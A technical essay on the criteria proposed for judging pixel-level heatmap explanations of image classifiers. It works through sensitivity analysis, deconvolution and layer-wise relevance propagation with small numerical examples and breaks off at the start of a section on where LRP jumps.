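# Criteria for judging pixel-level heatmap explanations: globality, continuity, image specificity, signed evidence and aggregability

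## Heatmaps, three ways to compute them, and the list of criteria

In research on image classifiers, a heatmap is an array that gives each pixel of an image a score for how much it matters to the classifier's output for that image. Software usually draws the array in colour, often with red for high scores and blue for negative ones, so that a person can compare it with the image. Heatmaps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to find out why a trained model produced a particular output. They are needed because deep neural networks pass an image through many layers of simple computing units, called neurons, and return a label and a number but no explanation that a person could read.

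Different methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same network and image. Nobody has a list of the pixels the network really used, so we can't check which heatmap is right. One alternative is to agree beforehand on the properties a good heatmap should have. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, listed such properties and judged sensitivity analysis, deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) against them. They concluded that only LRP has every property on the list.

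### Heatmaps and segmentation masks

A heatmap explanation differs from a segmentation mask, which marks each pixel as part of the object or not. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with three heatmaps of a handwritten 3. The first consists of random scores and carries no information. The second marks every pixel of the digit and nothing else, as a mask would. The third is a relevance heatmap, with high scores on the horizontal bar in the middle and on the empty area at the left, where an 8 would have strokes. The mask does not explain the classification, because the marked pixels alone do not suffice to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Much of the distinction depends on the gap at the left, which lies outside the digit.

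Masks and heatmaps differ in other ways too. In a heatmap, pixels outside the object can rightly score high if the surroundings help the classifier, as water behind a boat does. Heatmap scores also come in degrees, so a small detail such as an eye can weigh as much as a large surface. Pixels that count against the class can have negative scores.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP, had already tested the gap in the 3. Bach and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values running from −1 (white) to 1 (black). Then they took images of 3s and 4s, picked the pixels outside the strokes with the highest positive scores, and flipped each from white to black. The score for the correct digit fell fast, and the classifier's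 output for the 3s changed to 8. A mask would have given all of those pixels zero, which is why they refused to judge heatmaps against masks. The result depends on how the pixels are coded, because the LRP rules described below multiply each pixel's value by a weight, so a white background coded as 0 would have received no relevance.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used heatmaps to find objects. Their maps sometimes covered only the most distinctive part of an object, so thresholding a map was not enough to produce a full mask. As an extra step, they gave the top 5% of pixels to a colour-based segmentation program as foreground samples, and the program extended the region to the rest of the object. The procedure had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, which is respectable for a network trained only on image labels.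 The winning system, which was trained on more than image labels, had an error of 29.9%.

A heatmap should show what the classifier used, whether or not a person would have used the same thing. A random classifier yields uninformative heatmaps whatever the method, and a classifier trained without any 3s could not have learned that the gap on the left matters. Samek and colleagues make both points, but these are slightly at odds with their praise that the relevance heatmap of the 3 "reflects human intuition very well". Agreement with intuition is weak evidence for a heatmap, since a faithful heatmap of a badly trained network ought to look wrong to people.

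### Three backward passes

All three methods run the network in reverse: they place a number at the output and carry it back, layer by layer, until every pixel has a score. To follow them one needs the forward computation. In a filtering layer, neuron $j$ multiplies each input $a_i$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_j$, the bias. A ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero:

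$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j).$$

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of neurons. The final result is the score $f(x)$ for one class, taken before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

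Sensitivity analysis starts from a fact about linear models. If $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight measures its influence. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of $f(x)$. Simonyan and colleagues therefore computed the derivative for each colour channel of a pixel and kept the largest absolute value. In the general form that Samek and colleagues use, the score of pixel $p$ is

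$$h_p = \left\| \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right)_{c \in \{r,g,b\}} \right\|_q ,$$

where $q = \infty$ gives Simonyan's maximum and $q = 2$ the ordinary length of the vector. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, square the derivative instead. Each version throws away the sign.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, originally used deconvolution to see which pattern in an image had excited a particular neuron in a network. They set all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero and sent the remaining one down through a reversed copy of the network. Samek and colleagues instead start from the class output, so the method explains the classification, and they take the same norm over colour channels at the end.

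LRP starts with $f(x)$ and divides it among the neurons of each lower layer in turn, so that the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints on this division and stated that different algorithms can satisfy them. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and a claim about "LRP" may hold for only some of them. The relevance of a pixel is the sum over its colour channels, with the sign kept.

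At a max-pooling layer, all three methods send the signal only to the neuron that had the largest value in the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus call the recorded positions of these neurons "switches". The original 2015 version of LRP uses this winner-take-all rule, but Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing relevance among the neurons in the neighbourhood in proportion to their activations, so that the heatmap does not jump when a different neuron becomes the largest.

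**ReLU.** Write $R_j$ for the signal that arrives at neuron $j$ from above. The three treatments are

$$\text{gradient: } R_j \cdot \mathbf{1}(z_j > 0), \qquad \text{deconvolution: } \max(0, R_j), \qquad \text{LRP: } R_j .$$

Simonyan and colleagues compared the formulas for the gradient and deconvolution and found that they differ only at the ReLU layers. There, the gradient erases the signal wherever the neuron was inactive in the forward pass, while deconvolution ignores the forward pass and erases the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Erasing negative signals also removes all evidence against the class on the way down. LRP passes the signal through the ReLU unchanged.

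**Filtering.** Gradient and deconvolution both multiply by the weights in reverse:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij} R_j .$$

No activation appears in this formula. LRP brings the activations in. It looks at the contribution $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ that neuron $i$ made to neuron $j$ and gives neuron $i$ a matching share of $R_j$. The LRP-ε rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right)} R_j ,$$

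and with $\varepsilon = 0$ it becomes LRP-0. The constant ε is there because positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel. The denominator then comes close to zero and the shares grow without limit. A positive ε prevents this, but it swallows some of the relevance at every layer, and a very large ε swallows nearly all of it.

The other family of rules avoids the small denominator by handling positive contributions $z_{ij}^{+}$ and negative contributions $z_{ij}^{-}$ separately:

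$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{+}} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^{-}} \right) R_j , \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions receive relevance; this rule is called LRP-α1β0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the positive contributions together receive twice the relevance of neuron $j$, and the negative ones receive $-1$ times it, which keeps the total unchanged. This rule is called LRP-α2β1 because Montavon and colleagues write the formula with a minus sign in front of β and require $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The formula assumes that neuron $j$ has contributions of both signs. If all of them are positive, the β term is zero divided by zero, and the implementer has to decide what happens to its share of the relevance.

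Samek and colleagues ran LRP-α2β1 and LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. They took these settings from the 2015 paper without tuning them. Montavon and colleagues report that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow network, and that LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Practitioners also combine rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, describes tissue classifiers whose heatmaps come from LRP-ε in the fully connected layer and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers below.

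### A network small enough to compute by hand

An example image has three grey pixels with the values 2, 1 and 3. Filter F has the weights (2, −1) and filter G has the weights (−1, 1). Each filter covers pixels 1 and 2, then pixels 2 and 3. There are no biases.

Filter F gives 2·2 − 1 = 3 at the left position and 2·1 − 3 = −1 at the right. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and max-pooling keeps the 3. Filter G gives −2 + 1 = −1 and −1 + 3 = 2, which become 0 and 2, and max-pooling keeps the 2. The output neuron weights F's result by 2, as evidence for the class, and G's by −1, as evidence against it, so $f(x)$ = 2·3 − 2 = 4.

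*Sensitivity analysis.* The backward pass starts with a 1 at the output. Multiplying by the output weights gives 2 for F and −1 for G. Max-pooling sends the 2 to F's left position and the −1 to G's right position. Both neurons were active, so the ReLU passes both values unchanged. F's filter passes 2·2 = 4 to pixel 1 and 2·(−1) = −2 to pixel 2, while G's filter passes 1 to pixel 2 and −1 to pixel 3. Adding the contributions at each pixel gives derivatives of 4, −1 and −1. The heatmap shows their absolute values, 4, 1 and 1.

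*Deconvolution* starts its backward pass with the output value, 4. Multiplying this by the output weights gives 8 for filter F and −4 for filter G. The ReLU sets the −4 to zero, so G drops out of the explanation. F's filter sends 16 to pixel 1 and −8 to pixel 2, and taking the norm at each pixel gives the heatmap 16, 8, 0.

*LRP-0.* F contributes 6 to the output and G contributes −2, for a total of 4, so F receives relevance 6 and G receives −2. In F's left neuron, pixel 1 contributed 4 and pixel 2 contributed −1, for a total of 3. Pixel 1 gets 4/3 of 6, which is 8, and pixel 2 gets −1/3 of 6, which is −2. In G's right neuron, pixel 2 contributed −1 and pixel 3 contributed 3, for a total of 2. Pixel 2 gets −1/2 of −2, which is 1, and pixel 3 gets 3/2 of −2, which is −3. The heatmap is 8, −1, −3.

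The other LRP rules follow the same path with different shares.

| Method | Pixel 1 (value 2) | Pixel 2 (value 1) | Pixel 3 (value 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 8 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| Deconvolution | 16 | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| LRP-0 | 8 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 4.80 | −0.67 | −1.60 | 2.53 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 16 | −4 | −8 | 4 |

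Every method ranks pixel 1 highest, but the methods disagree about the other two pixels. Pixel 3 is the brightest of the three, yet it lowers the score: setting it to zero raises $f(x)$ from 4 to 6. LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-α2β1 assign it a negative value. Sensitivity analysis assigns it the same small positive value as pixel 2. Deconvolution assigns it zero because pixel 3 influences the score only through filter G. LRP-α1β0 also assigns it zero, so only some LRP rules can show evidence against a class.

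The scores from LRP-0, LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1 all sum to the 4 that went in, but their absolute values sum to 12, 4 and 28 respectively. A fixed total therefore does not determine how much positive and negative relevance cancels within it. LRP-ε with ε = 1 loses relevance at both filtering layers, from 4 to 3.2 and then to 2.53. In a network this small, ε = 100 would leave about a thousandth of the score. Real networks lose less because the sums inside their neurons are larger.

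LRP-0 and gradient × input give identical rows, and this is no accident of the numbers. Suppose the relevance of each neuron in some layer equals its activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. Without biases, the denominator of LRP-0 for an active neuron is exactly $a_j$. It cancels, which leaves

$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} w_{ij}\, c_j .$$

The new factor after $a_i$ follows the same recursion as the partial derivative. It is 1 at the output, so at the pixels it is $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Montavon and colleagues derive the product $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$ from a Taylor expansion and show that in a ReLU network without biases these products add up to $f(x)$. For such networks, the claimed contrast between LRP and gradient-based methods does not apply to LRP-0.

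### From scattered remarks to six properties

The list of criteria was developed between two versions of one paper. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) released the preprint, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, in September 2015, two months after the paper that introduced LRP. The preprint has no list and presents its arguments within the descriptions of the methods. Samek, Binder and colleagues object that in sensitivity analysis the step function at the ReLU makes the backward pass discontinuous and "consequently strongly local". They credit deconvolution with continuity but criticise it for using the image only at the max-pooling layers, discarding negative evidence and leaving the signal unnormalised. They give three technical advantages of LRP: it redistributes relevance properly over the whole image, it keeps the sign, and its filtering rule uses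 the activations. The only demonstration is a set of digit heatmaps from a network without pooling layers.

The journal version appeared online in August 2016 and in print in November 2017. In it, Samek and colleagues gathered the arguments into six properties under the heading "Theoretical Analysis" and added new illustrations, including a photograph of a scooter and a function of two variables. The preprint had treated globality as an effect of continuity, because a continuous backward pass was supposed to let features of the whole object emerge, but the journal version lists the two as separate properties. According to the preprint, a good heatmap should also be as sparse and non-random as possible, as measured by the size of the compressed image file. The journal version kept this measurement in its experiments but did not include sparsity among the six properties.

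The journal version lists six properties that a heatmap explanation should have. It should be *global*, indicating the features that make up a given car rather than only what would make it look more or less like a car. It should be *continuous*, so that a small change in the image does not produce a large change in the heatmap. It should be *image-specific*, which rules out a picture of what is typical of the class on average. It should separate *positive from negative evidence*. Its scores should permit *aggregation* over regions or data sets, which requires a meaningful normalisation. Last, there should be an *explicit mathematical relation* between the heatmap and the classifier's output, a requirement closely tied to aggregation.

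| Property | Sensitivity analysis | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | No, gives local explanations | "To some extent" | Yes |
| Continuous | No, changes abruptly | Yes | Yes |
| Image-specific | Not without pooling layers, on a literal reading | Only through the pooling layers | Yes |
| Positive and negative evidence | No | No | Yes |
| Aggregation over regions or data sets | No, scores not normalised | No, scores not normalised | Yes |
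| Explicit relation to the output | Yes | No | Yes |

The table is less one-sided than the paper's summary of it. Deconvolution meets the continuity criterion and partly meets the globality criterion. The gradient meets the criterion on relation to the output because a partial derivative is defined exactly in terms of $f(x)$, even though the derivatives do not add up to $f(x)$.

One entry depends on a change in wording between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint says that deconvolution is not image-specific in a network without pooling layers. The journal version says this of "both the methods", which in context can only mean deconvolution and sensitivity analysis. The wider claim is wrong for a ReLU network, because the step function in the gradient's backward pass depends on which neurons the image activated. The gradient can therefore differ between images even without pooling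 layers.

The LRP column has six "Yes" entries but doesn't name a rule, although in the worked example LRP-α1β0 fails to mark negative evidence and LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient × input. Samek, Binder, Montavon, Lapuschkin and Müller, who wrote the 2017 paper, were also among the six people who wrote the paper that introduced LRP, where Lapuschkin appears under the name Sebastian Bach. They therefore knew the method's strengths when they chose the criteria, and one criterion, an explicit relation to the output, is close to the constraint from which they had built LRP. They also ran an experiment that doesn't assume this constraint, destroying image regions in the order of their scores, and LRP came out ahead. Their verdicts may still be right, but each needs to be checked against the formulas and later work, which the following sections do one at a time.

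## Globality and the scooter on an empty street

The first property on the list is globality, which, according to Samek and colleagues, LRP has and sensitivity analysis lacks. If a network classifies a photograph as a scooter, a global heatmap marks the parts of the image that led to this classification, while a local heatmap marks the parts where a small change would raise or lower the scooter score.

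In this criterion, a "global" heatmap accounts for the whole score $f(x)$, and a "local" one accounts for small changes in the score. These words usually have different meanings. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, give the common definitions, in which a global explanation describes how a model behaves across a whole data set and a local explanation concerns one prediction. By those definitions every heatmap, including LRP's, is local because it belongs to one image. Samek himself has used the common meanings. With Montavon and colleagues, he described going from pictures that typify a whole class to explanations of single images as a move from global to local analysis.

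### The photograph

Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter and an empty street. Sensitivity analysis gives high scores to parts of the street. They accept this as a valid explanation in terms of gradients, because changing the street's pixels towards something like a motorbike could raise $f(x)$. But the empty street is hardly a reason to classify this image as a scooter, and the LRP heatmap concentrates on the scooter. They add that plain background often has noticeable sensitivity, which makes gradient heatmaps noisier than those from LRP or deconvolution.

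The photograph is weak evidence on its own, and the arithmetic behind the criterion is a stronger argument. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, so high values on the street don't show that larger changes would draw a motorbike there. They might produce noise that happens to raise $f(x)$; Samek and colleagues cite research in which a minor change to a whole image flips its label. The photograph also doesn't prove that the street contributed little. One could test this by covering the street with a grey patch and measuring how far $f(x)$ falls, but they give no such measurement for this image.

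### What the scores add up to

Take a classifier with two pixels and the score

$$f(x) = 4x_1 + x_2 .$$

For an image with the pixel values 0 and 3, the score is 3. The partial derivatives are 4 and 1, so sensitivity analysis ranks pixel 1 first. But the pixels contribute 4·0 = 0 and 1·3 = 3, so the whole score comes from pixel 2. Pixel 1 is like the empty street because it adds nothing now, but brightening it would raise the score quickly.

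Montavon and colleagues describe the difference through sums. If the score of each pixel is its squared derivative, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient:

$$\sum_i \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right)^2 = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2 .$$

In the example, the squared derivatives sum to 16 + 1 = 17, while $f(x)$ is 3. If we add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, say 0.1 times, pixel 1 goes up by 0.4 and pixel 2 by 0.1. The score then rises by 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7, which is 0.1 times 17. The squared derivatives divide up the rise in the score from such a step. They correctly explain a variation in $f(x)$ but, as Montavon and colleagues stress, not $f(x)$ itself.

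Deconvolution does no better on this example. It starts with the output value 3, multiplies it by the weights and returns 12 and 3, so pixel 1 again comes first. Samek and colleagues judge deconvolution to be partly global. That may fit how its heatmaps look on photographs, but it does not follow from the method's formula, which in a linear model gives the same ranking as the gradient.

### Multiplying by the input

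Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value turned the local scores (4, 1) into the contributions (0, 3). The same step works for a deep ReLU network without biases. Montavon and colleagues derived this from a Taylor expansion, but a shorter argument will do. Imagine dimming an image by multiplying all its pixel values by a positive number $t$. Every sum inside the network is then multiplied by $t$ as well. No sum changes its sign, so the same neurons stay active, and the largest neuron in each pooling neighbourhood remains the largest. Hence $f(tx) = t f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives

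$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

Gradient × input therefore divides up the whole score. Montavon and colleagues take the product to mean that a pixel is relevant if it is present in the image and the model reacts to it.

LRP-0 gives the same scores in such a network, as the three-pixel example showed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general result by comparing the methods at each nonlinearity. If a neuron turns its sum $z_j$ into the activation $\sigma(z_j)$, LRP-0 follows the chain rule for the gradient, except that the ratio $\sigma(z_j)/z_j$ replaces the slope $\sigma'(z_j)$. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the slope are 1 if $z_j$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, so the two methods agree, provided that max-pooling layers pass relevance only to the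 largest neuron.

For other nonlinearities, the ratio and the slope can differ greatly. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, has the value 0.5 at zero. At $z_j = 0.01$ its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful heatmaps for networks with such units, because a few pixels received most of the relevance. LRP can therefore be applied to sigmoids without giving a useful result, although Samek and colleagues count its applicability to all kinds of neurons as an advantage.

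Biases complicate the equivalence between LRP and gradient × input. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the input 2, the weight 1 and the bias 1, so its output is 3. Gradient × input gives the input a score of 2. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in LRP's denominator, so the input receives 2/3 of 3, which is also 2. The remaining 1 is assigned to the bias, so the pixel scores no longer add up to $f(x)$. Samek and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator, so the input receives 2/2 of 3. This preserves the total, but the score no longer matches gradient × input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also leaves the bias out of the rule and states the equivalence only for networks without biases.

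Programmers now use the equivalence to compute LRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends gradient × input for running LRP-ε with ε = 0 in linear layers, because it involves no fraction and so needs no stabilising constant. Samek and colleagues' verdict on globality therefore holds for heatmaps made from the size of the derivatives, but not for gradient × input.

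### Whether discontinuity makes gradients local

In their 2015 preprint, Samek and colleagues attributed the locality of sensitivity analysis to the discontinuous step function at each ReLU, and they kept this explanation in the journal version.

The linear example already counts against it. The classifier $4x_1 + x_2$ has no ReLU, and its derivatives are the same for every image, so nothing about them is discontinuous. They are local all the same. A second example shows that a discontinuous heatmap can be global. Let

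$$f(x) = x_1 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2).$$

At the image (1.01, 1) the score is 1.02, and gradient × input gives 2.02 and −1. At (0.99, 1) the score is 0.99, and gradient × input gives 0.99 and 0. A change of 0.02 in one pixel has moved both scores by about 1. Yet the scores add up to $f(x)$ in both cases. Since LRP-0 gives the same numbers, it has the same jump. (The example also corrects a statement by Sarpong and Commey, who write that the scores of gradient × input add up properly only if $f$ is linear. This function isn't linear. It only needs to scale with its input.)

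The old explanation is partly right. The gradient of a ReLU network describes the network exactly only while the same neurons stay active, and in a deep network a small change to the image can switch some of them on or off. This is not a problem for gradient × input in a network without biases, because dimming the image to zero switches no neurons. With biases, neurons can switch as the image is dimmed, so the derivative at the original image may be a poor guide to how the output changes along the way. Integrated gradients, a later method, averages the derivative along this path for that reason. Still, sensitivity analysis is local because it leaves out the pixel values, and a smoother backward pass would not change that.

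### When sensitivity is what one wants

Ancona and colleagues give an example in which the local answer is useful. Two investments $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce the capital $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ after ten years. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an investor's next dollar earns more in the second investment. If she has so far put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 of her 1,150 dollars. Both answers are correct, but an investor who confused them would misjudge either which investment produced most of her capital or where to put her next dollar.

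Higgs and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an experiment. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations used in weather research as a standard model of chaos. Because the equations are known, they could derive the expected sensitivities and contributions without using the network. The results differed by type of method, and they conclude that sensitivity and attribution methods answer different questions rather than competing to estimate one true explanation. In forecasting, sensitivity is often more interesting because small errors in the starting state can grow.

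Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, go further and defend gradients as the best explanation in some settings. They call scores $s_i$ locally quantitatively faithful if the scores predict the effect of small changes $h_i$ to the input:

$$f(x + h) = f(x) + \sum_i h_i s_i + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|} \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0 .$$

They prove that for a differentiable classifier only the gradient meets this requirement. The contributions (0, 3) from the linear example don't meet it, because they imply that raising pixel 1 by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged, but the score rises by 0.4.

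The proof is sound, but the requirement is almost word for word the definition of a derivative. Defining faithfulness by small changes therefore necessarily leads to the gradient, but someone who wants to know where the present score came from has no reason to accept that definition. The defence also gives little support to the scooter heatmap, because Potyka and colleagues restrict their recommendation to continuous data and blame the noisy gradients of image classifiers on pixel values being whole numbers. Their gradient scores also have signs, which sensitivity analysis as Samek and colleagues define it discards. It therefore fails a weaker requirement of the same theory, that a positive score must mean that raising the pixel's value raises the output.

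### Contribution compared with what

To answer the global question of how much a pixel contributed, we have to compare the image with one in which the pixel is absent, so we have to decide what absence looks like. For a linear model and a reference image $\tilde{x}$, the contribution of pixel $i$ is its derivative times $(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$, and the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$. Gradient × input implicitly sets $\tilde{x}$ to zero everywhere. Zero means black in many data sets, but it means something close to grey if the software first subtracts an average image, as is common.

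The choice of coding can therefore change a heatmap even if the classifier behaves the same. In the linear example, we can subtract 1 from both pixel values and add a bias of 5 to compensate. The image (0, 3) becomes (−1, 2), the function becomes $4x_1 + x_2 + 5$, and the score is still 3.

| Method | Original coding | Shifted coding |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0, 3 | −4, 2 |
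| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | 0, 3 | 6, −3 |

Sensitivity analysis is unaffected. Gradient × input now scores pixel 1 as evidence against the class. LRP-0, in the form that Samek and colleagues use, scores pixel 1 as the strongest evidence in favour, although the LRP-0 scores still add up to 3. A correct total therefore doesn't prove that the scores are divided sensibly among the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues made this objection in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), where they shifted a network's inputs and adjusted its first-layer biases to cancel the shift.

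Stating the reference answers the objection, at least for a linear model. Black was (0, 0) in the old coding and is (−1, −1) in the new one. If we choose black as the reference and measure each pixel from there, both codings give the contributions 0 and 3. The problem arose because the reference was unstated and its meaning changed with the coding. Stating a reference does not settle which one is right, though.

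Samek and colleagues want to explain the difference between the prediction and a neutral reference state, $f(x) = 0$. But this fixes only the score, and many images can have that score. In the linear example, the contributions are 0 and 3 when measured from black. They are 2.82 and 0.18 when measured from the nearest input with a score of zero, which has the values −0.71 and 2.82 if negative values are allowed. These contributions are the squared derivatives, 16 and 1, scaled down to add up to 3. In a linear model, then, sensitivity analysis with squared derivatives gives the same heatmap, up to scale, as dividing the whole score measured from the nearest input that scores zero. Local and global heatmaps are therefore more similar than the criterion suggests, and much of the difference between them comes from the choice of reference.

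Zero may also be the wrong score to call neutral. Samek and colleagues point out that LRP was designed for classifiers with two classes, where a score of zero means maximal uncertainty. Their own networks had many classes and were trained only to give the correct class the highest score, so they expect maximal uncertainty to lie at some positive score. They think this puts LRP at a slight disadvantage. Treating zero as neutral also weakens the claim that LRP explains the decision. Adding 10 to every class's score would leave every decision unchanged, but LRP would have 10 more units of relevance to distribute.

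Even with an agreed reference, "contribution" can mean more than one thing. In the three-pixel network with the image (2, 1, 3) and the score 4, LRP-0 assigned the pixels 8, −1 and −3. Setting one pixel at a time to zero and recording how much the score drops gives 6, −1 and −2. The reference is black in both cases. The drops are the true effects of removing each pixel alone, but they add up to 3 rather than 4 because the effect of removing one pixel depends on which others are still there.

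Recent work treats the reference as a choice that researchers have to make and report. Higgs and colleagues distinguish contribution methods with a fixed reference, gradient × input and LRP, from integrated gradients, where the user selects it. Sarpong and Commey list the reference among five choices that define a method, and name the all-zero input, the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image as common options. They demonstrate its effect with the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each input a contribution of ½. With (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second input differs from the reference. They regard each answer as valid for its own comparison.

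Benchmarks also involve a choice of reference. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of small models with known correct attributions, defines those attributions relative to a baseline, which is zero unless stated otherwise because people usually consider zero neutral. A method with a built-in reference of zero therefore matches the benchmark's default baseline, even if zero is a poor reference for the data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines tests that delete or insert pixels in order of their scores, and argues that the ranking of methods depends heavily on what the tester substitutes for the missing pixels.

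## Continuity and the maximum of two numbers

Under the continuity criterion, two nearly identical images, such as photographs taken a moment apart, should have similar heatmaps if a classifier gives them the same score. Samek and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two variables, for which the sensitivity analysis heatmap changes abruptly while the LRP and deconvolution heatmaps do not.

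Montavon and colleagues turned the criterion into a number. For a heatmap $R(x)$, they look for the pair of inputs at which the heatmap changes most for its distance:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2} .$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the two inputs. If the heatmap jumps anywhere, the ratio has no upper limit, because two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together.

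### One function, several heatmaps

Their test case is the larger of two non-negative numbers, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which they write as a small ReLU network:

$$f(x) = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 h_1 + \tfrac12 h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3\right),$$
$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) lie about 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.01 for both. The squared derivatives are (1, 0) at the first input, where only $x_1$ affects the output, and (0, 1) at the second, where only $x_2$ does. The scores therefore change by 2 in total, which is about 141 times the distance between the inputs. At a tenth of that distance, the ratio would be about 1,414.

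The LRP-α1β0 heatmap hardly changes between the two inputs. At (1.01, 1) the hidden neurons have the values 0.01, 0 and 2.01, so $h_1$ receives relevance 0.005 and $h_3$ receives 1.005. Only $x_1$ contributes positively to $h_1$, so it receives all of the 0.005. Both inputs contribute to $h_3$, and they receive 0.505 and 0.5 from it. The heatmap is therefore (0.51, 0.50), and at the other input it is (0.50, 0.51). The ratio is 1.4, the highest for any pair of inputs to this network.

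LRP-0 divides the relevance of $h_1$ differently. The contributions to this neuron are 1.01 and −1, which sum to 0.01, so $x_1$ gets 101 times the neuron's relevance and $x_2$ gets −100 times. This adds 0.505 to the score of $x_1$ and −0.5 to the score of $x_2$, and the heatmap becomes (1.01, 0). Gradient × input gives the same heatmap, as it must in a network without biases, and LRP-0 jumps in the same place.

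A positive ε removes the jump but leaves a steep slope. The table gives the heatmap at (1.01, 1); by symmetry, the heatmap at (1, 1.01) has the same scores in reverse order. The last column shows how the ratio behaves as the two inputs approach (1, 1).

| Method | Heatmap at (1.01, 1) | Ratio for this pair | Ratio as the pair closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis, squared | 1, 0 | 141 | No limit |
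| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | 1.01, 0 | 143 | No limit |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.001 | 0.96, 0.05 | 130 | 1,413 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 0.75, 0.25 | 71 | 141 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 0.172, 0.165 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.515, 0.495 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.51, 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Deconvolution | 0.505, 0.505 | 0 | 0 |

Of the two values that Samek and colleagues used, ε = 0.01 gives a continuous heatmap here, but for inputs a hundredth apart it is still half as steep as the gradient. With ε = 100 the ratio drops to 0.0003, but the scores sum to 0.0002 instead of 1.01 because ε absorbs nearly all the relevance. Relative to its own total, this heatmap changes about as fast as that of LRP-α1β0. Any method can do better on this measure by making its scores smaller, so the measure can't compare methods that work on different scales.

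Deconvolution scores even better on continuity, but only because it ignores which hidden neurons were active. It sends 0.505 through each of them, and each input number receives half the output as its score. The two scores are equal for every pair of numbers given to this network, even (5, 0), so the heatmap never jumps, but it also can't show which number is larger.

### Where LRP jumps

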